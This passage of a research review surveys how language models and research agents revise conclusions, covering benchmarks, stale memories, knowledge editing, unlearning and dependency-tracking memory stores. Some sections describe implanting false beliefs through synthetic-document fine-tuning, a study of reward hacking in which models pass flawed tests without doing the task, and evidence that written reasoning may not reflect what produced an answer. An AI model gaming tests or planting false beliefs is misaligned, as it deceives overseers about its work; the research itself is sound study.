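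Both versions of the item are necessary because a model that always ruled out the candidate who had lost priority would be right whenever the answer should change and wrong whenever it should stay the same. A model that always repeated its earlier answer would do the reverse. An earlier benchmark, ReviseQA, removed premises only when the answer should change, so it could not detect the first kind of model.

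#### The effect of brief reasoning

The models did better when they wrote a short reason before their second answer. Accuracy rose to 74.5% in cases where the answer should stay the same and dropped slightly, to 91.8%, in cases where it should change. In some of the remaining errors, the written reasons show that after one candidate lost priority, the model ignored it and compared only the other two.

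Park and colleagues ran the same test on three older sets of puzzles. In bAbI, the model has to use reports of a person's movements to determine where they are. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it has to decide whether a statement follows from some premises. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the ten models.

| Task | Before the withdrawal | Should stay: direct answer | Should stay: brief reasoning | Should change: direct answer | Should change: brief reasoning |
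|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

ProofWriter comes closest to the researcher's situation. In an illustrative item, Anne is blue and kind, blue people are quiet, and kind people are quiet. "Anne is quiet" has two justifications, so it still holds if "Anne is blue" is withdrawn. The models scored only 28.6% on such cases, but much of the problem was ordinary difficulty with logic puzzles, since they had initially answered only 52.7% of the questions correctly.

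The FOLIO figures also need careful interpretation because the right answer was always "true" or "false" before a change and "unknown" after it. A model that tended to answer "unknown" would do well on the changes and badly on everything else, whether or not the withdrawal affected its answers. The selection task has no "unknown" option, so it provides cleaner evidence.

Results also varied widely between models, which the average does not show. In the direct-answer condition of the selection task, Llama-3.1-8B kept an answer that was still right 91.1% of the time and changed its answer when it should have 96.8% of the time. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, changed its answer every time it should have, but kept an answer that was still right only 17.1% of the time. Language models therefore do not inevitably abandon conclusions they should keep, and larger models do not necessarily do so less often.

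#### Instructions and further training

Instructing the models helped only a little. Park and colleagues told five of them to judge from the remaining evidence and to keep the earlier answer if it still had support. In cases where the answer should stay, this raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points over the four tasks, while general advice to be careful raised it by 1.4 points. The specific instruction raised accuracy most on the selection task, by 8.6 points, and slightly lowered it on FOLIO.

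Fine-tuning (training a model further on examples of a task) worked much better. After it, all five models kept the right answer on the selection task at least 98.8% of the time. When Park and colleagues trained models separately for each task, the average gain on cases where the answer should stay the same ranged from 31.5 to 53.2 points.

But the models may have learned a shortcut. Once nobody has priority, the highest score always wins, so a model can get every item right by picking the highest score after any withdrawal, without checking what support remains. This explanation fits the small benefit on the other three tasks, where models trained only on the selection task kept between 2.0 and 6.0 points more of the right answers. To get a research agent to revise its conclusions properly, a developer would probably have to train it on many kinds of withdrawal and test it on kinds it had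 not seen.

### Keeping a conclusion that has lost its support

Other tests have found the opposite mistake. Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, first asked small models whether a statement followed from some premises, then added, removed or replaced one premise and asked again. Qwen3-1.7B answered 66.7% of the original questions correctly but only 46.7% of the revised ones. When it had answered the original question correctly and the edit changed the correct answer, it repeated its first answer 60% of the time. It was right every time the edit added a supporting premise, but wrong every time the edit removed a premise or added a fact that defeated the conclusion.

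The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "uncertain" to every revised question. That was the correct answer in every case of lost support, but Dhanda treats the result as a failure because the model abandoned its conclusions indiscriminately. The experiment covered only 20 or 30 puzzles per model, and none of the models had many more than four billion parameters, so the exact percentages mean little.

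Both sets of experiments included Qwen3-4B. It got none of Dhanda's ProofWriter puzzles with removed support right. In the tests by Park and colleagues, it was right in only 15.4% of the ProofWriter cases where the answer should change. On the selection task, however, it was right in every case where the answer should change, but in only 29.2% of the cases where the answer should stay the same. The model revises too little on ProofWriter and too much on the selection task, so a developer could not fix both problems by making it more or less likely to revise its answers in general.

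*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) had reported a related trade-off two years earlier, after testing about 30 models on a dataset called Belief-R. In one example, a woman has an essay to finish, and if she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library. A model should become less sure that she will study there after learning that she will do so if the library stays open, but not after learning that she will also do so if she has textbooks to read. Models that were good at revising conclusions when they should were often worse at keeping conclusions that still held. These models are now mainly of historical interest, and Belief-R only added premises, so it did not test what happens when support for a conclusion disappears.

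### Testing models against the AGM postulates

*AGM-Bench* tests more of a model's beliefs than puzzles with one question each can. It uses 2,400 artificial scenarios based on the AGM postulates and on Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for repeated revision. The seven models tested usually accepted the new statement (Success) and avoided contradicting themselves (Consistency). However, they systematically violated two conditions on how much else may change: Inclusion, which the benchmark uses as a test of minimal change, and the stability of unrelated beliefs.

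The success postulate is probably the easiest for a language model to satisfy, because the new statement is in its context and it only has to repeat it. Working out what the statement leaves untouched takes more inference. This fits the results of the selection task, where the models registered the withdrawal but often failed to check what still supported their answer.

When the models had to revise their beliefs repeatedly, they made both of the mistakes described above. They kept retracted information and gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Even where the AGM postulates permit the second mistake, it would be a serious fault in an AI researcher, because the researcher would lose good results every time it corrected a bad one.

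The two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision but got worse faster as the revisions continued. If current models had the same weakness, it would be a problem for automated research, which may involve hundreds of corrections. But both models date from early 2025, and developers have since improved long reasoning a great deal, so the result is a poor basis for predicting how current models would do. It is still a good reason to test them on long series of revisions.

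### Recognizing an outdated memory and acting on it

In all these tests, the experimenters stated the change openly. An agent that works for months will more often have to infer it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory out of date without mentioning it. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, then months later mentions a broken leg. The two remarks can appear among up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated conversation.

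The experimenters then put three kinds of question to the model:

- *Recognition:* does the user still cycle to work?
- *Resisting a false premise:* since the user cycles every day, what would be a good maintenance plan for the bike?
- *Acting on the change:* what would be a good way to commute this week?

The third question mentions neither the cycling nor the leg, so the model has to apply the new information without a reminder. In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact, such as where the user lives. In the other half, the new fact undermines a different one, as the broken leg undermines the belief about the commute. The old belief then in effect depends on the changed fact, but that link is not recorded. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for three of the models.

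| Model | Type of change | Recognition | Resisting a false premise | Acting on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | Same fact | 92.0 | 30.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | Linked fact | 69.0 | 14.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Same fact | 76.0 | 4.0 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Linked fact | 42.0 | 3.5 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Same fact | 35.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Linked fact | 9.0 | 2.0 | 17.0 |

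Gemini-3.1-pro scored 55.2% overall, the best of the existing systems, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. In many cases, Gemini and Qwen recognized that a memory was outdated but failed to account for this when giving advice. A research agent with this weakness might correctly report, when asked, that benchmark D contains leaked questions, but still plan its next experiment around a result from D. Developers therefore need to check what an agent does, as well as ask what it believes.

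Flaws in the scenarios may partly explain some of the low scores. In one, the user is used to the pace of life in Portland and later finds a scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The model is supposed to infer that the user has moved, but the user could be on holiday. The questions with a false premise raise another difficulty, because the question is the newest information the model has. If a user who earlier mentioned a leg injury asks for a maintenance plan for the bike they ride every day, the leg may have healed. A good assistant would mention the injury and check, but a model that takes the user's word for it is following something like the AGM postulate of Success. The failures on recognition and on acting are harder to excuse, because no such premise misleads the model there.

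Chao and colleagues also found that a memory program called LightMem usually did find the new information. For questions with a false premise, it retrieved the new remark 77.5% of the time, but the answer was still wrong in 99% of those cases. When a new remark arrived, the program often found the old memory it conflicted with, but it marked only 3.3% of these old memories as needing an update. Both versions then stayed in the store as if equally current.

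The team's prototype, CUPMem, marks outdated memories as soon as new information arrives. With the same underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It recognized about 90% of the outdated memories but acted on the change in only 32% of the same-fact scenarios and 43% of the linked ones. Marking a memory as outdated therefore does not ensure that the model uses the new one.

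### A model's own mistakes in its context

An earlier mistake can also make a model worse at steps that don't depend on it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

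Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. A model with 99% accuracy at every step would have an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Qwen3-32B, the best model tested, fell below an even chance within 15 steps, so its per-step accuracy must have dropped along the way.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. To separate new mistakes from inherited ones, they counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy at the hundredth turn was lower when the earlier answers contained more errors, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. They suggest this happens because developers train language models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain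 more.

Truth maintenance can't correct this kind of damage. Suppose a wrong total at turn 40 makes a wrong addition at turn 90 more likely. The model didn't infer the second mistake from the first, so a program that removed everything inferred from the first would leave the second in place. After finding several errors in one long session, the researcher should therefore be more suspicious of everything else from that session, including results that don't depend on those errors.

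Larger models did better with long, error-free histories but were still vulnerable to self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors after seeing its own earlier ones. Qwen3 models with *thinking* enabled, which reason at length before they answer, did not show this effect. Their accuracy at the hundredth turn stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Asking models to check their previous total before continuing gave mixed results, because the checking used up space and introduced new arithmetic mistakes. Showing non-thinking models only the most recent turns helped more, but that works only when the model no longer needs anything from older turns.

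The effect also depends on how hard each step is. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Qwen3 models of the same sizes that had failed to keep a running sum were able to keep a count that went up by one each turn. A running sum requires a lookup and a two-digit addition at every step, which leaves more room for error.

#### Follow-up experiments with newer models

Thinking may not protect models on every task. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) placed wrong answers in a conversation as though the model had given them, then asked the same question again. On 43 problems about shapes, this reduced accuracy by an average of 37% across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three did worse, including Gemini, which could use up to 2,048 tokens of thinking. However, this task repeated the question that the wrong answers had addressed, whereas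 each turn of the running sum brought a new word.

The number of repetitions also mattered. Nam and colleagues tested seven smaller models by placing the same randomly chosen wrong answer up to ten times before a difficult science question. With ten copies, at least three quarters of each model's wrong answers matched the planted one. An agent that finds the same conclusion in ten of its own notes should therefore check whether it derived that conclusion more than once. Training on conversations with planted mistakes made small models much more resistant to such mistakes, but it did not reliably help them correct their own over several attempts.

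These models had not been told that their earlier answers were wrong, but models can also repeat answers that new evidence contradicts. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), models answered questions about videos and then received further clues. When a new clue ruled out the model's previous answer, 14 open-weight models repeated it between 29% and 65% of the time. Four frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.3, did so between 14.7% and 29.4% of the time.

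A mistake in a model's written reasoning often doesn't lead to a wrong answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted an error into a model's reasoning and let the model continue. The model openly corrected the error 26.9% of the time and reached a wrong answer 27.8% of the time. In the other 45.3%, it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. The written step can't have determined the answer in those cases, which is evidence that a model's written justification may not describe what produced its conclusion.

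Earlier mistakes may be useful if the agent has already corrected them. According to *When to Intervene?* (2026), after agents had recovered from one error, they recovered from 56.8% of later errors in the same task, and from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type. Some of this difference may arise because a type of mistake that an agent can fix once is probably easy to fix again. But the results suggest that a history with a mistake and its correction is better than one with the mistake alone.

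### From puzzles to frontier agents

In most of these tests, models found it easier to register a change than to work out what it meant for their other conclusions. They gave up too much in some tests and too little in others. This difference may depend partly on how the model learns of the change. When someone announces a withdrawal just before repeating the question, the model may take the announcement as a hint that its answer was wrong. It tends to carry on as before if the change is only implied in a remark from months ago. The ProofWriter results don't fit this pattern, however, because models there kept unsupported answers even after an explicit withdrawal.

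The support-withdrawal results can't show how often a frontier system would drop a justified conclusion, because the largest model that Park and colleagues tested has 32 billion parameters and the models wrote at most a short reason before answering. A frontier model would likely do much better on the selection task, given the improvement from brief reasoning and the effect of thinking on the running sum. Even so, success on the puzzle would not guarantee success in research, because a puzzle with three candidates is far easier than a real store. In the puzzle, the model can see all the remaining evidence at once and knows exactly which statement someone has withdrawn, whereas a research agent may have to find the replication that still supports c1 among thousands of notes.

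The existing results on frontier models come from different tasks, and none covers the newest models. They show that the problem had not disappeared by 2026, at least when changes are implied or a model's own answer has been refuted. An experiment with agents also shows why simply deleting a mistake from the text may be the wrong remedy.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents at 319 points where the agent had entered a wrong value during a task such as filling in a weekly plan. They edited the agent's history in different ways and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They measured how many of the next few entries that needed filling or fixing were right at the end.

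| Change to the history | Entries right at the end |
|---|---|
| A note with no useful content | 51% |
| A note identifying the mistake and giving the right value | 66% |
| No change | 50% |
| The wrong action rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

The last edit gave the model the right value, just as the truthful note did, but it also implied that the work was done while the plan still contained the mistake. The two edits differ in other ways too, such as who appears to be speaking, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of honesty. A second experiment also suggests that truthful messages work better. After an agent had tried to change a database, Pakhomov and colleagues varied both the message it received and whether the change had been made. When the change was missing, the agent completed 28% of tasks after a message reporting success and 45% after one reporting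 failure. When the change was present, it completed 49% after a message reporting success and 38% after one reporting failure.

Clearing the history also removes the agent's explanation of what went wrong, as *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) points out about small agents that repeat a command they have just seen fail. In the video experiments, however, removing earlier replies helped some models about as much as telling them the replies were wrong. The difference may be that a wrong answer about a video changes nothing outside the conversation, while a research agent's wrong conclusion may already have affected a dataset, a plan or another agent's notes. A research agent should therefore normally keep the mistaken entry, mark it as wrong, and list what still needs repair.

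## Experiments on removing a conclusion from a model's weights

An agent can mark an entry as wrong only while the entry exists as text. If developers train a new model on the agent's notes and papers, they adjust its weights slightly to make each document more probable. Each document changes many weights, which also affect what the model writes on many other subjects, so the weights contain no separate entry for c1 ("M beats the baseline") that anyone could delete.

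Training also loses the links between conclusions. Suppose developers train a new model on the hypothetical researcher's reports about c1, c2 and c3. The model may assert c2 because a report stated it, rather than because it inferred c2 from c1. If developers later change the model's answer about c1, its answer about c2 need not change, because the weights contain no list of justifications connecting the two.

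### Four ways to change a trained belief

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) count a model as believing a statement if it behaves as though the statement were true. Most experimenters use "believe" in roughly this sense.

*Direct editing* changes selected weights to replace one association with another. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program AlphaEdit treats a block of weights as a table of keys and values. The key is the model's internal activity at the last word of a subject, such as "cake baking", and the value leads to an answer, such as 350°F. AlphaEdit changes the block so that the same key leads to 450°F.

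*Synthetic-document fine-tuning* changes a model's belief by training it further on documents that assume the new claim is true. Developers use a language model to generate thousands of these documents, including articles and textbook passages.

Both methods replace an old claim with a new one, as revision does. *Unlearning* is closer to contraction, because it only tries to remove a statement. The simplest version, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the chosen text less probable. Negative preference optimization also makes the text less probable, but it compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, which makes the process more stable.

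Developers can also *retrain without the source* by returning to a model that never saw the faulty text and training it on everything else. This resembles removing an entry from a belief base and working out the consequences again. Researchers usually judge unlearning by how closely the unlearned model matches the retrained one.

### Whether consequences follow an edit

If a model learns that someone has moved from Paris to Rome, it should also change its answer about which country they live in. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark for such related changes, and reported that prominent editing methods often failed to make them. The benchmark tests one edit at a time and checks facts at most two steps away from the edited fact.

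The benchmark's scores can overstate how well a method works, because they cover only the edits that took effect. When *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the benchmark to 100 edits, between 18 and 99 of them counted toward the scores, depending on the model and method. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), which uses a collection of 11,427 facts, reports that edits can also cause disturbances far outside their subject.

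Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, compared edited models with an exact standard. They trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, on sentences about an artificial world in which some facts made others likely. Where a person had studied, for instance, affected their probable occupation. The team could therefore calculate what an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which adjusts its probabilities exactly as the evidence requires, should believe after an edit. For a person *s*, that reasoner averages over the schools *s* may have attended:

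p(occupation | *s*) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school | *s*)

Suppose ten sentences place her at school A, and the edit counts as 1,000 sentences placing her at school B. The reasoner starts with a count of one for each school, so if these are the only two, the probability of B is 1,001/1,012, or about 99%. If 70% of B's graduates and 10% of A's are politicians, the reasoner should be about 69% confident that she is a politician.

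After the edit, the trained model always gave the new answer to the edited question. On dependent questions whose answers should have changed too, its agreement with the ideal reasoner fell from 97% before the edit to 1% afterwards. Its answers about other people barely changed. This small model had not learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, so we can't use the 1% figure to predict how current systems would behave.

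Hase and colleagues raise a conceptual problem that will also apply to later models. If someone edits a model to believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both might be American, or both Canadian. AGM theory leaves such choices to a selection function, and an editing program has to make them with no record of which belief has better support.

### How firmly models hold implanted facts

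Slocum and colleagues tested larger changes in a larger model. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using a persuasive prompt, AlphaEdit or synthetic documents. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity. For the synthetic document method, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They then tested whether the model applied each claim in other tasks. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven and account for it when estimating bakeries' equipment maintenance costs. They also challenged the model, for example by telling it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns.

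Direct editing did poorly throughout. Prompted models used the claims but often abandoned them when challenged. Models trained on synthetic documents used the claims and usually defended them, except for the most absurd claims. Making a reasoning model think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, hardly weakened the implanted beliefs.

Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for tasks that required the model to apply the claim. However, that description already included some of the claim's implications, so the model may have read some of them instead of inferring them.

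An automated researcher could follow this recipe by accident, because its notes, plans and papers might all take c1 for granted in different ways. Implanted beliefs typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, which a heavily used system could write fairly quickly. A claim about a new method also does not contradict anything in the model's earlier training. In a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues could use internal representations to tell most implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge, but not false claims about events after the model's training data ended. A model that had absorbed c1 this way might well resist a correct note that c1 was wrong.

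A model can pass such tests and still hold the old belief. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied *reward hacking*, in which a model passes a flawed test without doing the task. Models that learn this in training can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Jose and Stastny fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model then expressed that view in every belief test, even when challenged.

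But when they trained it to reward hack, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. Its training runs averaged between 0.37 and 0.55 across ten measures of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Putting a similar message in the prompt during training did prevent the problem. Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, a link the model didn't already have, also changed its later behaviour as intended. Synthetic documents may therefore be better at adding an association than at overriding one. That is discouraging for retraction, because a developer who trains a model on documents denying c1 is trying to override a conclusion the model already holds.

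### Removing a fact along with its support

As with a store, removing a fact from the weights achieves little if what remains still implies it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call the removal of a fact *deep* if the model can no longer derive it from what remains. If K is the set of facts the model knows, U the set it loses, and Ω(K∖U, R) everything that the rules R derive from the rest, the model has deeply unlearned k when

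k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R).

This is the Success condition for contraction, except that a short list of rules replaces full logic. Suppose k is the fact that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross. A model that forgets only k can still deduce it if it retains the facts that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Wyatt's father. It must also forget one of those two facts, and either is enough. For more than half the facts about their invented families, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts that a model could forget to prevent the deduction.

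Researchers tested four unlearning methods on four models, the largest with eight billion parameters. The methods could remove the target fact itself without much damage to the model's other knowledge. But when the model also had to be unable to deduce the target from other facts, the methods either failed to prevent the deduction or erased more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to limit that damage in newer models. Their program searches for chains of facts that support the target, then selects the set of facts that the model is least confident in among those that would break every chain if removed. A reasoner with an entrenchment ranking would similarly give up its least entrenched beliefs first. The team chose 100 facts about Harry Potter characters for each model. The table shows the results for gradient ascent, in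 percent. "Support weakened" measures how far the model's confidence in the supporting chains fell.

| Model | Facts to forget | Support weakened | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 79.9 | 88.5 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all support | 96.3 | 70.7 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and cheapest cut | 92.6 | 74.5 | 88.6 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 55.2 | 88.8 | 74.0 |
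| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all support | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and cheapest cut | 69.0 | 90.5 | 69.8 |

The 100% for Gemma is not evidence of successful removal, because the model could no longer answer any question on the reasoning test correctly. The minimum cut avoided that collapse but left nearly a third of the support in place. It also worked less well with more targets. Averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen, the support score fell from 99% with 50 targets to 73% with 200.

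Deep unlearning traces a conclusion back to the facts that support it. A researcher that has found a false premise must also trace forward to the conclusions the premise helped produce, and removing a fact's support does not correct those conclusions.

### Why the weights may not determine the right correction

Suppose a learning program stores only the smallest number it has seen. It stores 3 after seeing either {3, 5, 9} or {3, 8, 9}. If someone then withdraws the 3, the correct new value is 5 in the first case and 8 in the second. A program that receives only the stored value and the request to forget 3 can't determine which value is correct. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) use a similar example in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* and prove that several standard learning methods have this problem.

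The same difficulty arises with the researcher's c1. Suppose one model learned c1 from a researcher who relied only on the benchmark, and another learned it from a researcher who also had a replication. If their training texts stated only the conclusion, the two models could be identical. Yet when p1 fails, the first model should give up c1 and the second should keep it. The proof doesn't rule out success for a model that has memorized enough of its training data. Large language models do memorize some of theirs, but developers can't count on that including the relevant part.

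The order of training also affects unlearning. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to each. The loss of accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 20% between orders. Models usually forgot the unwanted material most slowly when they had learned it last. This material was refusals of unsafe requests, so the pattern may not hold for facts. If it does, an agent's newest and least tested conclusions would be the hardest to unlearn.

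### The cost of retraining and of correcting a store

Retraining avoids these problems, but the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes even partial retraining as prohibitively expensive for models with billions of parameters. Developers can divide the data into shards so that only one part of the system needs retraining, but they have to do this before training. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved earlier in training, to estimate and counteract the effect of particular data. This method often outperforms other unlearning methods and doesn't require full retraining.

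Suppose developers train a model with 70 billion parameters every week on a billion tokens of its own research, and after the thirteenth week they find an error from the first. They would have to restore the checkpoint from before the error and repeat all 13 rounds of training. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and reading takes two.

| Correction | Tokens | Operations |
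|---|---|---|
| Reread 62 dependent notes in an external store | 62,000 | 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| Fine-tune on 40,000 synthetic documents | 20 million | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Repeat 13 weekly rounds of training | 13 billion | 5 × 10²¹ |

Using the synthetic documents takes about a thousand times as much computation as rereading the notes, and repeating the training takes about 650 times as much as using the documents. Slocum and colleagues also paid about $80 per claim to generate their documents. Any experiments the researcher has to rerun would add the same amount to all three methods.

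Retraining also requires the developers to know which later texts depended on the error, a requirement the table leaves out. The texts from the second week onwards came from models that had already learned the error, so if the developers remove only the original report, the retrained model will learn the error again from those texts. The developers can't work out from the weights which texts depended on it. Even retraining therefore relies on an external record of justifications, unless the developers throw away everything the system wrote after the error.

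Some memories inside a model are easier to correct. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) describes a system that adds each fact to a memory vector in a form it can recompute. Subtracting one fact's contribution reduced correct recall of that fact from 82.5% to 4.3%, close to the 3.8% expected by chance, while recall of the other four facts stayed at about 84%. Ordinary training doesn't keep each fact's contribution separate.

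### Choosing where to keep a conclusion

Almost all of these experiments changed a single planted fact or a list of separate ones. None of them corrected p1 and checked which conclusions survived in a model that had derived c1, trained on it, used it to derive c2, and then trained on c2. Planted facts may also be a poor substitute for a model's own mistakes. Hase and colleagues point out that most editing tests replace true answers with false ones, although earlier work had found that correcting a model's mistaken beliefs was harder.

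A model that keeps its conclusions outside its weights may fail to retrieve a note or act on it, and it gives up prompted claims more easily than ones it was trained on. Sutradhar and Roger reduced these problems by training one model, based on Qwen3-8B, to accept whatever fact appeared in a marked part of its prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, it acted on new ones without citing the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions, up from 9%. When challenged, it still abandoned a fact more often than models fine-tuned on that fact. This could be an advantage for a research agent, since it would make wrong conclusions easier to correct. Their model also kept most of its ability to distinguish real things from invented ones, which models fine-tuned on one false fact lost.

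Repeatedly correcting a model through training can make it worse at earlier tasks. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) reports this decline in a model that accumulated updates from training material it wrote itself. A safer design keeps each update separate until it passes a test. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model tries out an edit without changing its own weights, and can withdraw the edit after a check on practice problems it hasn't seen.

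A system that can choose should therefore keep c1 and its justifications in an external store, at least until others have tested c1 independently. If its developers do train on such conclusions, they should save a checkpoint before each training round and list the stored conclusions used in that round. When p1 fails, they will then know which rounds it affected and which conclusions to leave out if they train again.

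## Tests of AI memory systems that repair dependent conclusions

In 2026 several research teams built external memory stores for AI agents that record which conclusions depend on which entries. They revived the idea behind truth maintenance systems, except that a language model now draws the conclusions and sometimes also records the links. After someone corrects an entry, a program follows the links and withdraws, marks or recomputes the conclusions that depended on it. The teams disagree about how many of those conclusions the program should act on.

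### Descendants, changed answers and stale conclusions

Chae and colleagues distinguish three sets of conclusions. F(X) is the right answer to a question given the source facts X, and y is the stored answer. A correction changes the facts from X⁻ to X⁺.

| Set | Members | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Descendants | Every conclusion that rests on the corrected fact, directly or through others | reachable by links |
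| Update-sensitive | Descendants whose right answer changes | F(X⁻) ≠ F(X⁺) |
| Stale | Descendants whose stored answer is now wrong | y ≠ F(X⁺) |

If every stored answer was right before the correction, the stale conclusions are exactly the update-sensitive ones. The two groups differ when the agent has also reasoned badly. In one simulated case, a project was ready to launch if it met at least two of four conditions. According to the agent's source facts, it met two, but the agent stored "no". One of those facts was wrong, and correcting it raised the count to three. The right answer was "yes" before and after the correction, so the conclusion was not update-sensitive, but the stored "no" was still stale.

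The team ran 50 simulated episodes. In each, an agent monitoring a supply chain received 24 source facts about companies and places with invented names, such as whether a port was open. Six of the facts were wrong. The team checked each fact twenty steps after it arrived and replaced it if it was wrong. Meanwhile, the agent answered yes-or-no questions by applying a given rule to its memory, and stored the answers. Six questions each depended on four source facts, and later questions combined earlier answers in a chain of up to five levels. The models GPT-5.6-luna and deepseek-flash played the agent in separate runs.

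Correcting the source fact alone was not enough. Across 462 later questions, accuracy was 0.907 when a stale conclusion remained in memory and 0.996 when the experimenters removed it. Replacing the stale conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same form gave 0.991, so its content lowered accuracy, not the extra text.

The damage was greater on a public benchmark where the agent must look up one fact to find the next. In 38 cases, a later update invalidated an intermediate answer that the agent had stored. GPT-5.6-luna answered 55.3% of these cases correctly when it kept the invalidated answer, compared with 92.1% when it stored no intermediate answers. For deepseek-flash, the figures were 76.3% and 97.4%.

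### Why half the links were enough

Chae and colleagues recorded the links by giving a language model each new conclusion, the rule behind it and the entries then in memory, and asking which entries materially supported the conclusion. At the greatest depth, the recorded links led from the corrected facts to only 50–51% of the conclusions descended from them, but to 95% of the stale conclusions in the GPT-5.6-luna runs and all of them in the deepseek-flash runs.

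Which links the store kept mattered more for reaching stale conclusions than how many it kept. The team also built random sets of links, with the same number of true and false links at every conclusion as the model had recorded. Pooled over all five depths, the random links reached only 66–68% of the stale conclusions, while the model's links reached 98–100%.

#### Certificates

This is because the model nearly always recorded a *certificate*, a set of grounds that guarantees the conclusion whatever the other grounds turn out to be. For example, if the rule is "yes if A or B" and both A and B are true, either one alone is a certificate for "yes".

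Suppose the store records only the link from A. If B turns out to be false, the program finds no link to follow and leaves the answer alone, which is right because A still holds. If A then turns out to be false too, the program follows the link from A, and the agent applies the rule again to the current values of A and B and changes the answer to no. The missing link from B causes no error in either case. If A and B had both been false at the start, the certificate for "no" would have had to include both, because the answer would change if either became true.

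If a program records a link only when changing that one fact would change the answer, it misses links to conclusions that have more support than they need. For example, if a rule requires two of four conditions and three hold, changing any one of them makes no difference, so the program would record no links. Two later corrections could then overturn the answer without the program detecting it. Links chosen this way reached 83–85% of the stale conclusions.

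Chae and colleagues prove that certificates are sufficient under certain conditions. The links between questions and the rules for answering them must stay fixed, no question may depend on its own answer, and each rule must give one definite answer. The theorem also requires that:

1. The agent computes each answer correctly from the entries it rests on.
2. The recorded links for each answer include a certificate.
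3. After a correction, the program invalidates every answer it can reach through recorded links. The agent then re-derives those answers in order, from grounds to conclusions, using the current values of all the entries that each rule requires, including entries with no recorded link. It records a new certificate each time.

Every stored answer then matches what the current source facts imply, even if several corrections arrive at once. The proof considers two cases. If the program doesn't reach an answer, nothing in that answer's certificate has changed, so the certificate still implies the same answer. If the program does reach it, the agent recomputes it from entries that already match the current facts. An answer can still be wrong if it rests on a false fact that nobody has corrected.

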